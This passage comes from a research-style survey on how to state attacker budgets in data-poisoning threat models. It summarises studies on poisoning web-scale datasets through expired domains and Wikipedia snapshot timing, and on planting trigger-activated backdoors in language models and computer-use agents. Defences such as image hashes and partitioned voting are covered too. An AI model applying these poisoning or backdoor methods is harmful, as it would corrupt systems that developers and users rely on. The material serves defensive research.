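The third premise holds only for some kinds of data. Someone who has taken over a web page can write anything on it, so a large change is no harder than a small one, and it makes sense to count changed pages. But the stealthy attackers that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe often prefer many small changes to a few large ones. An attacker who makes every sensor read slightly high has edited the whole dataset. A limit of ten items excludes this attack by assumption, even though it may be the one a factory should worry about.

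Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also dispute the fourth premise. Most of the defences they review assume that the defender knows what fraction of the data is poisoned, which they call unrealistic, and a wrong estimate can harm the model even if nobody has attacked it. This is a good objection to defences that discard a fixed share of the data, but it has less force against certificates, because the learner can report after training how many edits each prediction is guaranteed to withstand. The learner of Hanneke and colleagues does this, and for most inputs the reported number is close to the number of edits the learner was designed to withstand. The defender can then consider whether an attacker could make that many edits. Designing the learner still requires a guess about k, which determines how many models to train.

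The fifth premise is convenient for theorists but does not describe attackers. The chained bound from differential privacy also weakens so quickly as the number of edits grows that it would be a poor reason to choose this kind of budget if the other premises were false.

### What it costs to reach the data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a dataset an attacker with little money and no inside access could change. Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Users download the images from those addresses. An attacker who buys an expired domain name can replace the images at its addresses, but can't change the captions, which are part of the list.

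| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

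At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. An attacker may need fewer. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, choosing ones with suitable captions on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. In 60% of their attempts, a model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture worked more than 90% of the time.

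The attacker in this example pays for domains, each of which may hold thousands of images. If a domain costs $12 a year, $60 buys five of them, with an average of about 8,000 images each. A limit of 40,000 edits and a limit of five purchases then describe the same attack. The limit on purchases is more useful to a defender, who could partition the training data by domain, train a separate model on each part, and have the models vote. Each purchase could then corrupt only one model's vote, however many images it covers. The usual method assigns each image separately, which would spread a domain's 8,000 images over all the parts.

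Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site. In 2022 these snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before its turn. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time of copying to within about half an hour, and about a third of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on how fast an account can edit to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

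Some of these attacks have since become harder. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image changes at all. The most popular download tool can now check images against these hashes. A downloader who uses the check discards every altered image, which stops the attack completely but also removes many harmless images. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed taking the articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent edits. They looked for signs that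 anyone had already bought domains to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M and found none.

More recent work studies text that outsiders can add to other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern collection of training text. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore control about 0.004% of that collection. But English Wikipedia has roughly seven million articles, so this share is about 450,000 documents. Whether such an attacker is weak or strong depends on whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters.

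### Results that depend on the share

Proofs about learning usually express the budget as a fraction of the data. Gao and colleagues show that if an attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, a learner can make its error arbitrarily small by collecting more data. This holds, for example, if the attacker can edit √n of n items, which is 1% of 10,000 items but 0.1% of a million. They also show that if the budget grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker can push the expected error to 100% in some problems.

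Hanneke and colleagues worked out what happens in between, when the attacker can always replace a fixed share η. If some available rule classifies everything correctly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of order

dη

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of how flexible the available rules are. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula. Beyond a certain point, more data does not help, because the attacker's budget grows along with it.

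A learner can achieve an error of this order by taking a vote among separately trained models. If the attacker makes ηn edits to n items, the learner divides the items by position into 4ηn parts and trains a model on each.

1. Each replacement affects one part, so the attacker can corrupt at most a quarter of the models.
2. To make the majority wrong about an input, the attacker needs at least another quarter of the models to be wrong about it without any help.
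3. Each part has 1/(4η) items. A good learner with that many items has an error of order 4dη.
4. If the models are wrong 4dη of the time on average, a quarter or more of them can be wrong together on at most 16dη of the inputs.

No learner can do much better. Suppose d senders each account for a share η of an office's mail, each sends either only spam or only ham, and knowing which kind one sender sends reveals nothing about the others. An attacker who wants the filter to misjudge one of these senders can replace all of that sender's training emails, about ηn of them. The learner then has to guess, and is wrong half the time. These senders account for a share dη of all mail, so the error is about dη/2. Hiding the learner's random draw from the attacker doesn't help, because the altered training set contains no information about which kind of mail the sender sends.

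These results concern single predictions that the attacker has chosen. A fraction also seems to be the natural unit for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a share ε was corrupted at random, alongside matching models on clean text. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and found that the relative increase roughly follows a power law:

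Δ(ε) ≈ C·ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, which is unexpected. Parameters that are optimal for clean data minimize the loss on that data, so if poison moves them by an amount proportional to ε, the loss should rise in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the loss varies smoothly with ε. They suggest that the real exponent differs because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. In a simplified model with such data, the exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in step with the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful, where q is smaller when extreme examples are more common. With q = 4, halving the share of poison reduces the damage by 37% in the first case and by 65% in the second.

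In the experiments with real language models, the same fraction of poisoned data did not always do the same harm, because both C and a changed during training and grew with the size of the model.

### Results that depend on the number

The strongest evidence for setting the limit as a count comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether larger models, which train on more text, need more poison. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. For each set-up, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data, and they trained each combination three times,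 for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted it as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

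Other tests had the same result. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. When they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

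Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues against reading too much into the figure of 250. Producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, leaking private data, and the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

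A harder behaviour seems to need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model that operates a computer to run a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the original training text of 100 billion tokens, then gave the model a full course of clean further training. The table shows how often their largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts when a rare trigger was present.

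| Share of poisoned text | Approximate number of documents | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The last two rows are in the wrong order, probably by chance, since each comes from a single training run. With 2,500 documents the backdoor hardly ever worked, but it was still detectable because the model never ran the command without the trigger. With a trigger that occurs naturally in a user's request, the success rate at 0.1% was 92.7%. These results don't refute Souly and colleagues. All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share rose and fell together, and we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

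*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model call a hidden tool, and the study counted it as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were 49% of the data, but installation became common from about 1,000. The installation rate showed no steady trend as the share changed. The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden, because models began to misbehave without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, which makes them easy to catch.

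In one case, adding clean data helped the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model answer in German if the user's name is Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. Adding clean examples in which the user had a different name made the backdoor work. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were. Presumably the model learns that the name matters only when it trains on both kinds of examples. A defender who tests suspicious examples by training on them alone could therefore conclude that they are harmless.

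This complicates the idea that more poisoned examples always do more damage, but it is consistent with the definition of Ma and colleagues. Their attacker may make *up to* k changes, so raising k never weakens the attack. The attacker can make fewer changes, or use some of them on ordinary-looking examples that make the others work better.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

These results differ partly because they are about different learners. Gao et al. and Hanneke et al. prove how much poisoning the best possible learner can withstand, while Souly et al. measured how poisoning affects ordinary training. If 250 edits are enough to poison a dataset of any size, the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, which is the case in which a robust learner exists.

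But such a learner may be useless in practice. To withstand 250 added documents, a defender needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so perhaps 600 models. If those models split the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on, each would get about 430 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 22 million parameters, roughly 600 times smaller than the one being replaced.

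The lethal dose conjecture says that the number of poisoned items a learner can tolerate in a dataset of N is on the order of N/n, where n is the number of clean items that the best learner needs. The intuition is that with that many poisoned items, a random sample of n items will usually contain at least one, so the learner can no longer gather enough clean evidence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves this in several special cases. In one, the data fall into groups and the learner only has to match each group to its label. In another, each class is a round cloud of points. In a third, the learner can only memorise, because one input gives no information about another.

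A mail archive illustrates the third case. Suppose 500 senders write equally often, each sends only spam or only legitimate mail, and nothing else about an email is informative. The filter needs at least one training email from a sender to classify that sender's mail, so it needs on the order of 500 emails in total. In an archive of 10,000, each sender has about 20 emails, so changing about 20 is enough to mislead the filter about one sender. In an archive of 100,000, it takes about 200. Both are 0.2% of the archive, so a fraction is the right unit for the limit.

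If one of the senders wrote three emails years ago and then stopped, an attacker who wants to change how the filter treats that sender needs about three edits, however large the archive becomes. The conjecture covers this case too, because the random sample needed to include one of the three emails grows with the archive, so n grows as fast as N and N/n stays the same. The limit should therefore be stated as a count in this case.

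A backdoor's trigger phrase presumably almost never occurs in ordinary text, so more clean text provides almost no evidence about what should follow it. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents doesn't have to grow with the amount of clean text, though not why it is 250 rather than one. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison to learn the behaviour. They also note that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset dilution by clean data. That can't be the only reason the number stays constant, because the result also held when they changed the amount of text but not the model.

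An attack on general quality is at the other extreme. Nearly every clean document teaches a language model something about grammar and common facts, so the evidence against the poison grows with the dataset. The conjecture considers one prediction at a time, so it is a poor guide to how much poison such an attack needs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture overestimates the effect of general attacks, because the edits that change one prediction may not change another.

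So the choice of unit depends on whether the clean evidence about the attacker's target grows with the dataset, and on how the attacker gets in. Someone who posts comments by hand can manage a certain number a day, regardless of the size of the developer's crawl. If an attacker has compromised one brand of sensor, they control a certain share of the readings, however many the factory collects. Stating both k and the size of the dataset lets readers use either unit.

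The conjecture also implies that a defender can withstand more edits by learning more efficiently, since N/n rises as n falls. "Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning" tested this on the partitioning defence of Levine and Feizi. A better method of generating altered copies of the training images let each model reach the same accuracy with less data, so more models could be trained. The number of edits that the vote could withstand roughly doubled on small photographs and more than tripled on pictures of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

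### Penalties and prices

A plain count treats the attacker as someone who spends the whole budget and then stops. In 2015 Mei and Zhu proposed an attacker who weighs damage against effort instead. In the notation used for J, such an attacker would

minimise J(D̃) + λ·E(D, D̃)

where E is the effort of turning D into D̃, for instance the total squared size of the changes, and λ says how much the attacker minds the effort. There is no hard limit. Suppose that blocking an invitation to tender is worth $5,000 to the rival bidder and each junk email costs $10 to send. Another email is worth sending as long as it raises the chance of success by more than 0.2 percentage points.

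Unlike a limit on the number of edits, the penalty accounts for whether an attack is worth the effort. The two are closely related, because a dataset that minimises the sum also does the most damage possible for the effort it takes. But a defender can't turn the penalty into a guarantee without knowing λ, and an attacker motivated by spite rather than profit may not mind the effort.

Blanc and Valiant keep a hard limit but give each kind of edit its own price. A cost function ρ(z, z̃) states what it costs to change item z into item z̃, and the attacker can produce any dataset for which

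(1/n) Σᵢ ρ(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ) ≤ 1

Each change can be given a weight, with the total weight of the attacker's changes limited to the number of items. If every change has weight 1/η, the attacker may replace a share η of the items. An infinite weight forbids a change, so a model in which the attacker can change only labels gives changes to features infinite weight. For an archive of 10,000 emails, the weights may add up to 10,000. If relabelling an email has weight 100, because any clerk can do it, and rewriting one has weight 1,000, because that requires breaking into the server, the attacker can relabel 100 emails, rewrite ten, or relabel 50 and rewrite five.

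A threat model can give each edit a price that reflects its difficulty, but adding up these prices ignores any savings from making many edits together. At equal prices, 8,000 images cost 8,000 times as much as one, even if they are all on a domain that the attacker bought for $12. To account for this, the defender has to treat the whole domain as one item.

A limit can also take into account how much each item changes. For an attacker who acts before seeing the sample, Blanc and Valiant apply the limit to distributions. A function ρ measures the size of the change from one item to another, and the attacker may replace the true distribution with any other that can be reached by changing items with an average ρ of at most 1. If ρ is the distance between the two items divided by a radius r, the permitted distributions form a Wasserstein ball of radius r around the true one. The Wasserstein distance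 between two distributions is the smallest average distance that items must be moved to turn one into the other.

Suppose a factory has 1,000 temperature readings and r is 0.1 degrees. An analogous limit on the readings themselves would let the attacker raise all of them by 0.1 degrees, or ten of them by 10 degrees. Both attacks change the average by 0.1 degrees. A budget of ten edits would rule out the first attack but allow the second, and would even let the attacker raise the ten readings by 1,000 degrees. A Wasserstein ball is therefore a better description of an attacker who makes many small changes to avoid detection, but a worse one of an attacker who has taken over a few devices and can make large changes as easily as small ones. A Wasserstein ball also requires a sensible measure of distance, which is hard to find for text. Adding the word "not" to an email barely changes it by most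 measures but can reverse its meaning.

### Unlimited additions with correct labels

In the 2021 model of Blum, Hanneke and others, an attacker with one known target may add any number of correctly labelled items. This model suits a service that takes submissions from anyone but has trustworthy staff to label them, because an attacker there could exceed any fixed budget.

Defence is possible because a correctly labelled example is always consistent with the true rule, but such an example can still cause errors. Suppose an email is spam if it has more than five links, and a learning algorithm has to estimate this threshold from labelled emails. In the clean data, the ham email with the most links has three and the spam email with the fewest has ten. The algorithm puts its threshold halfway, at 6.5, and correctly classifies a spam email with seven links. The attacker then submits a harmless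 email with five links, correctly labelled ham. The threshold moves to 7.5, and the algorithm now misclassifies the email with seven links as ham.

One correctly labeled example was enough to change that prediction, but even a million more could not make the filter misclassify an email with two links or with twelve, because any threshold that fits the clean data classifies both correctly. The attacker's examples can only narrow the range of thresholds that fit. The uncertain range between three and ten links also shrinks as the office collects more of its own mail.

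This example is unusually simple. Gao and colleagues describe the results of Blum and others as both positive and negative, so some problems are learnable against this attacker and others are not. The model also assumes that every item has a correct label that someone reliably assigns. But a newsletter that half its readers call spam has no correct label, and neither does most of the text that language models learn from.
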